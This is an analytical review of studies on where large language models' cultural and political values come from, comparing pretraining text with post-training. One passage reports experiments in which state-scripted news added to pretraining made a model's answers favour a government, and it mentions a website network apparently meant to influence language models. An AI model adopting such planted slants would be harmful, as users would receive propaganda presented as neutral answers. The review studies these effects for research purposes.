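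*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that internet penetration explained a fairly modest share of the variation in error, between 8% and 24% depending on the model. Income per person explained between 11% and 27%. The task was to predict how much support for climate action people perceive, not their values. But income explained at least as much of the variation as internet penetration, so a study that leaves out income could overestimate how much the amount of text matters.

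A simple count of each country's text doesn't explain the results for the most recent models. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5) how people in 40 countries would answer the ten questions used to make the Inglehart-Welzel map. The models' answers placed countries an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from their real positions on the map. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the map's centre.

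The models were most accurate for Iran, with an average error of 0.09, and least accurate for Thailand, with 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Yet Common Crawl has about eight times as many pages in Japanese as in Persian. GPT-4o had done better on Japan than Kazemi and colleagues' regression predicted, so the ranking of countries may depend heavily on the model and the measure.

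Daryani and colleagues also found that the models' picture of a country was somewhat out of date. For countries whose values had changed measurably, they identified the survey wave that best matched each answer. On average, that wave was older than the latest one by between 4.5 years for Gemini and 7 years for Claude. Pretraining corpora contain text from many years, which could produce such a lag.

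### Whose values appear when nobody names a country?

A model's default answers are a better test of whose values it has absorbed, because the prompt doesn't tell it whom to imitate. In the best-known study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao and colleagues, the default answers of all five OpenAI models were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that telling the later models to answer for a particular country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries.

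Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were all on the self-expression side, including the four from Chinese developers. On the other axis, six were secular and four traditional, so calling all of them Western overlooks a large difference in their answers about religion and authority.

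Models that probably learned from much the same text could also be far apart. The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were 4.8 units apart, twice the largest shift that Nguyen and Ahmad produced by changing a prompt's tone. They describe even that shift as comparable to the distance between countries. (Their units differ from Daryani and colleagues'.) If training text alone determined a model's position, these two models should have been close together.

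Nguyen and Ahmad doubt Tao and colleagues' explanation that the lean comes from the training data, because Chinese models and a model adapted to Arabic did not move towards Chinese or Arab values. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a developer's home country determines a model's values. It is a weaker objection to the training-data explanation, because Chinese developers also train on a lot of English text. The Arabic model refused to answer the question about national pride, so it had no valid position. The researchers also asked all the questions in English.

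Czolgowski and Iyasele also found that the developer's country was a poor guide to whose answers a model matched. They compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from those three countries, and none did best for its home country. Qwen3-4B, the Chinese model, was least accurate on Chinese people, and no other model scored as low on any of the three populations. It was also the smallest model, which could explain its low accuracy overall but not why it did worst on China.

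The models' default answers are not an average of the world's opinions. When Daryani and colleagues asked about "a population of adults", the answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. Guessing the centre of the map for every country would give an average error of only 0.40.

A close match with a country can still be misleading. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with 66 countries and regions on 144 questions. They had each model state what percentage would choose each answer, and calculated

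A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. N is the number of possible answers. Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose the four answers to a question, and the model gives the same percentages in reverse order. W is then 1 and A is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, so even a model that gets the order backwards can have a fairly high score.

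The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile and 0.786 for Egypt. But the world average matched Chile's opinions even better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the high score doesn't mean that the model had absorbed a Chilean outlook. To show that a model favours a cluster, a researcher would have to account for how close each country in it is to the world average.

### Asking in another language

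If a model associates each language with the people who write in it, changing the language of the prompt should change the values in its answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with eight models, ten countries and three kinds of prompt. In over 82% of the 240 combinations, the model's answers matched the country's opinions better when the prompt was in the local language than when it was in English. The table shows the scores for China and Germany.

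| Prompt | China, eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, switching to the local language helped about as much as naming the country in English. For GPT-5, the newest of the eight models, naming the country helped much more, and also switching to the local language then made hardly any difference. The language of the prompt may affect a capable model less once the prompt names the country. If so, language would matter most in ordinary conversations, where people rarely mention their nationality.

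Jian and colleagues found that prompts in the local language generally improved accuracy, but not for every model. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages.

A better match in the local language could also come from how a model uses the answer scale in that language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) controls for this by comparing prompts about four societies in each society's own language with prompts about all four in a single language. If Chinese prompts make the answers about every society more moderate, the language has changed how the model uses the scale rather than whose views it expresses.

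Language also affects open-ended advice. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small and medium-sized models 20 questions in six languages. The questions covered subjects such as health, business and education and contained no cultural clues. The researchers translated the answers into English and had another model classify each one by the culture it reflected. The classification usually matched the original language, such as Indian for Hindi and Latin American for Brazilian Portuguese.

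However, an answer can have a local setting without reflecting local values. An answer in Hindi may mention rupees or an Indian school exam but still give advice based on American ideas about how much say parents should have in a child's career. Jain and Chopra did not compare the answers with surveys.

### Fluency without agreement

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models' replies become more like the views of a language's speakers as the models get better at that language. They used three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They had each model imagine a survey of random people, without naming a country, and write down the replies. They then compared the share of replies in favour of each topic with survey results for the language's speakers.

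Gemma models with better scores on language tests also matched speakers' opinions more closely in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and it was reversed in Dutch. The highest correlations with people's opinions were only about 0.4.

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may matter only up to a point. A model needs enough Danish to express Danish opinions, but better grammar doesn't help once it writes well. Language tests measure skills such as understanding a passage or answering exam questions, which a model can learn from translated text that contains no Danish opinions.

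The best predictor of agreement was consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when the researchers repeated a topic. Part of this is a matter of arithmetic. In standard test theory, if c_m is the consistency of the model's answers and c_s that of the survey's, the highest correlation one can expect between them is

r_max = √(c_m × c_s)

Some of the apparent disagreement between the models and the public is noise, because neither the models' answers nor the surveys are perfectly consistent. The surveys' consistency ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across countries, and the models' was lower. If a model's consistency were 0.25 and the survey's 0.75, the expected correlation would be at most 0.43, even if the model's underlying opinions matched the public's perfectly.

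Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers were closer to American opinions than to those of the language's speakers. In English, all six models were closer to Americans than to English speakers as a whole. Five were closer to Americans than to the language's speakers in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese.

The researchers included Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country. They reasoned that answers in these languages should reflect Danish and Dutch values if pretraining text determined a model's values, and American values if post-training in English did. The results fit neither prediction. The amount of text doesn't explain them either, because Dutch has more web text than Danish but its answers showed more American bias.

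### Does religion or language group the countries?

Among Wikipedia's editors, shared language explained more of the links between countries than shared religion did. None of these studies tests whether the same is true of models' values, and the map they use makes it hard to tell because it labels some groups of countries by religion, such as "Protestant Europe", and others by language, such as "English-speaking". The groups also reflect shared history, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). A model near both groups could owe its position to Protestant writers, English text or the wealth of those countries.

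Neither language nor religion neatly separates the countries that models match best from those they match worst. Liu and colleagues suggest that English and Spanish text explains the close matches with the United States, Canada and Chile. But DeepSeek-R1 also matched Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well. Its poor matches included Egypt and Libya, which are mainly Arabic-speaking and Muslim, and Myanmar, which is neither.

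Daryani and colleagues' results match the country clusters more closely. Three of the five places with the largest errors, Thailand, South Korea and Japan, are in the same cluster on Karimi and colleagues' map, although each has its own language. But China, Indonesia and Vietnam are also in that cluster, and at most one of them was among the five. Geography would describe the pattern as well as the clusters do.

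Their data would allow a better test. If m_i is the position that a model gives country i and s_i is the country's real position, the error is an arrow on the map:

e_i = m_i − s_i

Two countries have similar errors if their arrows point in the same direction, which the cosine measures. Because the real positions have been subtracted, a true resemblance between two countries would not count as confusion. The 40 countries form 780 pairs, enough to include language, religion and clusters in one regression.

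The sample also separates language from religion unusually well. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Morocco share Arabic and a Muslim majority, while Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Pakistan and Turkey have Muslim majorities but other languages. The arrows for all nine should look alike if religion groups the errors, but only those for the first four should if language does. A similar test compares Spanish-speaking Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay with Brazil and the Philippines, which are mostly Catholic but have other main languages. Spain isn't in the sample, so the researchers could not check whether models treat it differently from Mexico.

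### Do survey questions measure a model's values?

Some researchers doubt that these positions mean much, partly because several survey questions make little sense for a model. The ten questions behind the map include how happy people are, whether they have signed a petition and how proud they are of their nationality. A model has no nationality and has never had the chance to sign a petition. *Measuring the Machine* also points out that some questions concern people's experience more than their values. Kazemi and colleagues removed such questions, as did Liu and colleagues, but anyone who uses the standard map has to keep them.

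*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the map but replaces its survey questions with scenarios. It converts the probability of each of the model's answers to the original survey scale. Scenarios may be closer to how people use a chatbot, but the result depends on whether each scenario tests the same value as the question it replaces.

A second objection is that the answers are too unstable. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

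noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much the answer varies when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is how much it varies between 30 wordings, and σ_culture is how much the average answers differ between models. The ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases. The question on abortion was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.38. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer all 30 wordings of it.

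The 42% figure probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined effect if they are independent. If both are 1 and σ_culture is 1.5, adding them gives a ratio of 1.33, while the usual formula for independent errors, √(1² + 1²) / 1.5, gives 0.94. The signal is also the difference between models rather than between countries, so if every model gave nearly the same answer, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio high, even if all the answers were clearly closer to Sweden's than to Egypt's. Most of the models were also small. Models available only through their developers' services had a median ratio of 0.46, compared with 1.05 for the open ones, although GPT-4o was among the least reliable.

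The third objection is that a model's preferences depend on what it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries, for example by which has the more interesting culture. The models chose either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two of these settings. All five models leaned more towards richer countries when they had no task, and more towards poorer ones when writing the video blog script.

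On the other side of the dispute, Trhlik and colleagues cite Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who argue that models have coherent values. Across 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, larger models' choices were more consistent with one another, and they remained stable when the researchers reworded or translated the questions. Trhlik and colleagues' own results partly support this, since the broad order of a model's preferences stayed the same when the task changed, but the finer rankings did not.

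Daryani and colleagues avoid some of the instability by asking models what percentage of people would choose each answer, then averaging ten attempts. They cite evidence that such percentages barely change with the wording of the prompt, with correlations above 0.96. This is a good defence of tests that name a country, because those tests are meant to measure what the model has learned about Mexicans or Thais.

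A model's estimates of how people would answer a survey are less convincing as evidence of its default values. If a model estimates that 40% of adults would call abortion unacceptable, its own advice on abortion could still lean either way. A single answer from the model itself is closer to what a user would see, but such answers vary most with the prompt. To test whether a model's answers in Spanish are closer to those of people in Spain or in Mexico, researchers would therefore need to use many wordings and realistic tasks, and count refusals separately.

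## How much of a model's values comes from pretraining?

Nobody has yet measured what share of a model's values comes from pretraining. Researchers have shown that adding certain text in pretraining can change a model's political answers, and that brief post-training can change its stance on immigration. Comparing finished models can't show how much each stage matters, because two companies' models differ in corpus, size, design and post-training. Researchers have to train matched models or follow one model from its base version through post-training to separate these causes.

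### Forty small models

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with the same design, tokenizer and training procedure. Each had 310 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some were trained only on English, and others on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. Most of the text was suitable for children, such as picture-book stories, conversations with carers and film subtitles.

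Two models trained separately use different coordinates for the numbers that represent each word. The researchers therefore used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's coordinates to match the other's. They then took 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress", and located each of them along 50 contrasts, such as red and white, sacred and secular, or individualism and collectivism. If p_A(w) and p_B(w) are the positions of concept w in models A and B, their disagreement on a contrast is

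D = average of |p_A(w) − p_B(w)| over all concepts

Even two English-only models disagree somewhat if their training starts from different random numbers, known as the seed. The researchers subtracted this ordinary disagreement:

Δ = D(English-only, bilingual) − D(English-only, English-only with another seed)

The result was above zero in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions). The table shows the median for each condition. The last column shows that median divided by the average disagreement between English-only models, which was 2.26 after the shorter training run and 3.20 after the longer one.

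| What the two models had in common | English documents | Median Δ | Increase over ordinary disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total amount of training | Same | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total amount of training | Different | 0.32 | 10% |

The shifts are consistent but small. When the amount of English was the same, the median shift was about the size of the standard deviation between pairs of English-only models (0.18). The researchers trained each bilingual model with only one seed, so the shift for any single language is uncertain.

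It's also not certain that the second language caused the shifts. The bilingual models trained for twice as long as the English-only models when the amount of English was the same, and saw half as much English when the total amount of training data was the same. Longer training could explain the shifts in the first case and less English in the second, although Mukherjee and colleagues argue that neither difference can explain a result that appears under both conditions. Comparing English-only models from the shorter and longer runs would show how much training time matters by itself.

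As a control, the researchers tested 100 common physical terms, including parts of the body, which should have little to do with culture. These shifted by an average of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts. So adding a language seems to change how a model represents English words in general, not especially those about family, religion or politics.

The researchers also didn't check whether the shifts matched any country's values, for example by comparing the Persian-English model with survey answers from Iran. They warn against treating the contrasts as scores for a culture. They measured the models' internal states, which may change without affecting what a model writes.

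Researchers could still use the same models to test whether the co-editing clusters matter more than language family. On Karimi and colleagues' country map, China and Indonesia share a cluster although their languages are unrelated, while Ukraine and Bulgaria are in different clusters although their languages are related. If the clusters matter more, Chinese and Indonesian should move English concepts in more similar directions than Ukrainian and Bulgarian do.

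### State media in the training text

There is stronger evidence that pretraining text affects what a model says about politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched CulturaX, an open corpus filtered from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with these articles.

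About 3.1 million (1.64%) of CulturaX's Chinese documents matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of this text.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of state-controlled news by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model with little Chinese in its original corpus. They trained one version on scripted news, one on other state-controlled news about similar events, and one on random Chinese documents from CulturaX. They then gave each version the same kind of English post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers about China were more favourable to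 the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, scripted news most of all. The original model and the one trained on random documents both answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and to Chinese in traditional characters, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

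This is good evidence that pretraining text can influence political answers, and that English post-training doesn't necessarily remove the influence. It's harder to infer how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before, and the new articles came at the end of its pretraining. A commercial model is trained on similar articles mixed with a huge amount of other text, some of it critical of the Chinese government.

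Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English. For questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75% of pairs. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

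They extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more the models favoured its government when answering in its language instead of English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. State media may not be the cause, since people in less free countries may also avoid criticising the government in their own writing, but either would affect the models through pretraining text.

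The country clusters would miss much of this pattern. Twelve of the 37 countries are in the cluster that contains the former Soviet republics, Romania and Turkey. They include Estonia, whose media are among the freest in the world, and Turkmenistan, whose media are among the least free. Their shared cluster would suggest similar results for the two countries, whereas press freedom would predict opposite ones.

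Favouring a government is also different from sharing its people's values. A model can repeat official praise for China's political system without giving typical Chinese answers about divorce or religion. State media could move a model away from public opinion if they present views that few people hold. Each of the 37 countries has a language largely to itself, so the results can't show what happens when countries such as Spain and Mexico contribute text in the same language.

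*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media in pretraining corpora from 136 countries, not only China, and in 114 languages. Some developers try to remove such text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter for Russian state propaganda, added partly in response to a network of more than 190 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models. With such filters, developers can affect a model's values before post-training begins.

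### Adding Wikipedia articles about a culture

Nobody has run the equivalent of the Llama 2 experiment with Wikipedia's coverage of different countries. The nearest study, *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used models that had already been through post-training. For each of ten cultures, it trained a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, on World Values Survey answers, Wikipedia articles about the culture, examples of social norms from the NormAd dataset, or combinations of these.

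They then had the models decide whether texts in different languages were offensive. An adapter for Korean culture, for instance, should do best on Korean texts. If M(i,j) is the score of culture i's adapter on culture j's texts, the measure of distinctiveness for n cultures is

C = (1/n) Σ_i [M(i,i) / max_j M(j,i)]

It equals 1 if no adapter does better on a culture's texts than that culture's own.

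| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and social norms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that adding descriptive text consistently makes the models more culturally distinct than survey answers alone do. The reported scores support this for text about social norms but not for Wikipedia text. Adding Wikipedia text to the survey answers improved Llama's score by 0.02 and slightly lowered the other two models' scores. With all three sources, no model scored higher than with the survey answers alone.

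The measure would equal 1 even if all ten adapters performed identically, because each would tie for the best score on every culture's texts. Qwen's high scores could therefore mean that its adapters were distinct or that they were nearly the same. Judging whether a sentence is offensive is also only a distant substitute for answering questions about values. The study also combined Argentina and Mexico into one Spanish-speaking culture.

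The same text can affect different models differently. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on datasets in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, using 9 to 13 datasets per language. They measured properties of the datasets, such as variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning, then tested the models on cultural knowledge, values and norms. No single property predicted performance across models and languages. A forecast based only on a country's Wikipedia articles would probably not hold across them either.

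### What post-training changes

Post-training can shift a model's stances within a few hundred or thousand steps. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion, and repeated the questions at intervals during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

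The largest changes came in the first stage, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and answers. The researchers compared two popular sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, which contains artificial examples, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training. After training on Alpaca, that probability hardly rose, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

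The two versions of the Llama model had the same pretraining, so the difference between them must come from the datasets used in later training. The creators of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration, so a developer can pass on values without intending to.

In the next stage, a model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on two common preference datasets changed the model's stances little, although one of the three training methods raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style or length and took similar positions. When the researchers made their own pairs with opposite positions, another method changed the model's stances much more, especially in a direction the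 model already favoured.

It is often unclear whose preferences such data represent. Bhatia and colleagues point out that many widely used preference datasets contain artificial answers scored by another model. Even when people score the answers, the trained model's views may not match the public's. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) cites work by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback leaned left compared with American demographic groups and poorly represented people aged 65 and over.

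Comparisons of base and chat models also suggest that post-training matters. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe David Rozado's finding that most chat models lean left on political tests, while their base versions are fairly neutral. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a base model has not learned to answer questionnaires, and one that chose answers at random would also score near the centre.

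Post-training moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines how models choose between cultural norms and personal preferences. Post-training moved Llama furthest towards personal preferences and Qwen slightly, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. The developer's country doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese but moved in opposite directions.

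### Less disagreement within countries

Ziaei followed one model through each stage of post-training to see whether it could reproduce disagreements within a country. The model was the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, along with versions called Tulu 3 that had been through further stages. Each prompt described a real participant in the World Values Survey, including age, religion and general outlook, and asked the model to answer as that person. The measure compares the standard deviation σ of the model's answers with that of people's:

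r = σ_model / σ_people

A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. The survey participants came from five rich Western countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others, including Brazil, China and Nigeria.

| Stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
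| After training on examples | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After learning from preferences | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| Final version | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

The base model's answers varied slightly more than people's in both groups. Training on examples made them vary less than people's, particularly outside the West, and the later stages barely reversed this. The base model's wide spread could be noise, but its distributions of answers were also closer to people's than those of any other model in the study. Part of the change may come from the prompt format, because the base model received prompts as plain text and the others received them as a conversation.

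Extra training on survey answers raised accuracy to 57.9% but made some countries' answers almost uniform. The spread of Nigeria's answers fell to 11% of the real spread. The model gave the lowest possible answer for all 1,544 people when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Many people would prefer a chatbot to reject domestic violence, but a model that always does so is a poor guide to what Kenyans think. In this model, the gap between the two groups of countries appeared only in post-training, which suggests that pretraining isn't always the cause when a model treats people outside the West as all alike. Qwen3.5, a smaller model, had almost no such gap, so the effect may also depend on the base model.

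### Do models resemble their makers' societies?

If developers determine a model's values, Chinese models might express more typically Chinese values than American models do. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026). They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned," and converted the answers into scores on Hofstede's six dimensions of culture.

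As groups, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as people in the two countries on all six dimensions. But this comparison included only statements where the groups gave different answers, which exaggerates the contrast. The researchers also questioned the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so language could have caused some of the differences.

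They also report each model's average score in English, on a scale from −2 to 2, across all statements relevant to each dimension. These scores show a different pattern.

| Dimension | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | GPT-4.1 (US) | Qwen2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Individualism | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
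| Avoidance of uncertainty | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Long-term orientation | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.34 | −0.61 |

On all six dimensions, Llama is closer to DeepSeek than to GPT-4.1, the other American model. GPT-4.1 is closer to Qwen than to Llama on five. With only two models per country, differences between individual models could easily outweigh any national pattern. The surveys of finished models also found that the developer's country poorly predicts a model's values.

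Negru and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models their makers' values, because the web is too large for developers to have manipulated it much. They didn't test this explanation. Developers could also influence a model's values in pretraining without manipulating the web, by choosing how much Chinese text to include or which websites to filter out.

### Where each explanation falls short

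Pretraining text explains differences between languages better than post-training does. A developer has no obvious reason to make a model friendlier to a government when people ask about it in that country's language, especially where the press is least free. The text available in each language could easily produce this pattern. Pretraining could also explain why a model knows what Mexicans think about abortion, since developers are unlikely to teach this for every country in post-training.

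However, pretraining can't explain why the same base model becomes neutral on immigration when trained on one set of examples and supportive when trained on another. Nor does it easily explain the distance between the two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the map of values. Post-training more easily explains these differences, as well as the similar default values of models from different countries if their developers use similar examples.

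The two explanations also overlap. WildChat's answers came from a model that had learned from web text, so a developer who trains on them passes on some of what that model learned in pretraining as well as OpenAI's choices. Newer pretraining corpora also contain text from post-trained chatbots.

To estimate the share of each stage, researchers could train models on several corpora and give each one several kinds of post-training. A model's score v would then have four parts:

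v = average + effect of corpus + effect of post-training + effect of the combination

Suppose two pretraining corpora and two sets of post-training examples produce four models. With the first corpus, 50% or 70% of answers support immigration, depending on the examples. With the second, 40% or 60% do. Changing the corpus shifts support by 10 percentage points, and changing the examples shifts it by 20. Because variance is proportional to the square of these differences, pretraining accounts for 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%, of the variation.

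If the corpora were less alike and made a difference of 30 points, pretraining's share would rise to 69%, even though the effect of post-training hadn't changed. So no single percentage can apply to all models. A more useful experiment for the co-editing clusters would be to train one model on Spanish text from Spain and another on the same amount from Mexico, then give both the same post-training. If their answers on abortion still differed as the two publics do, the difference would have to come from the pretraining text.
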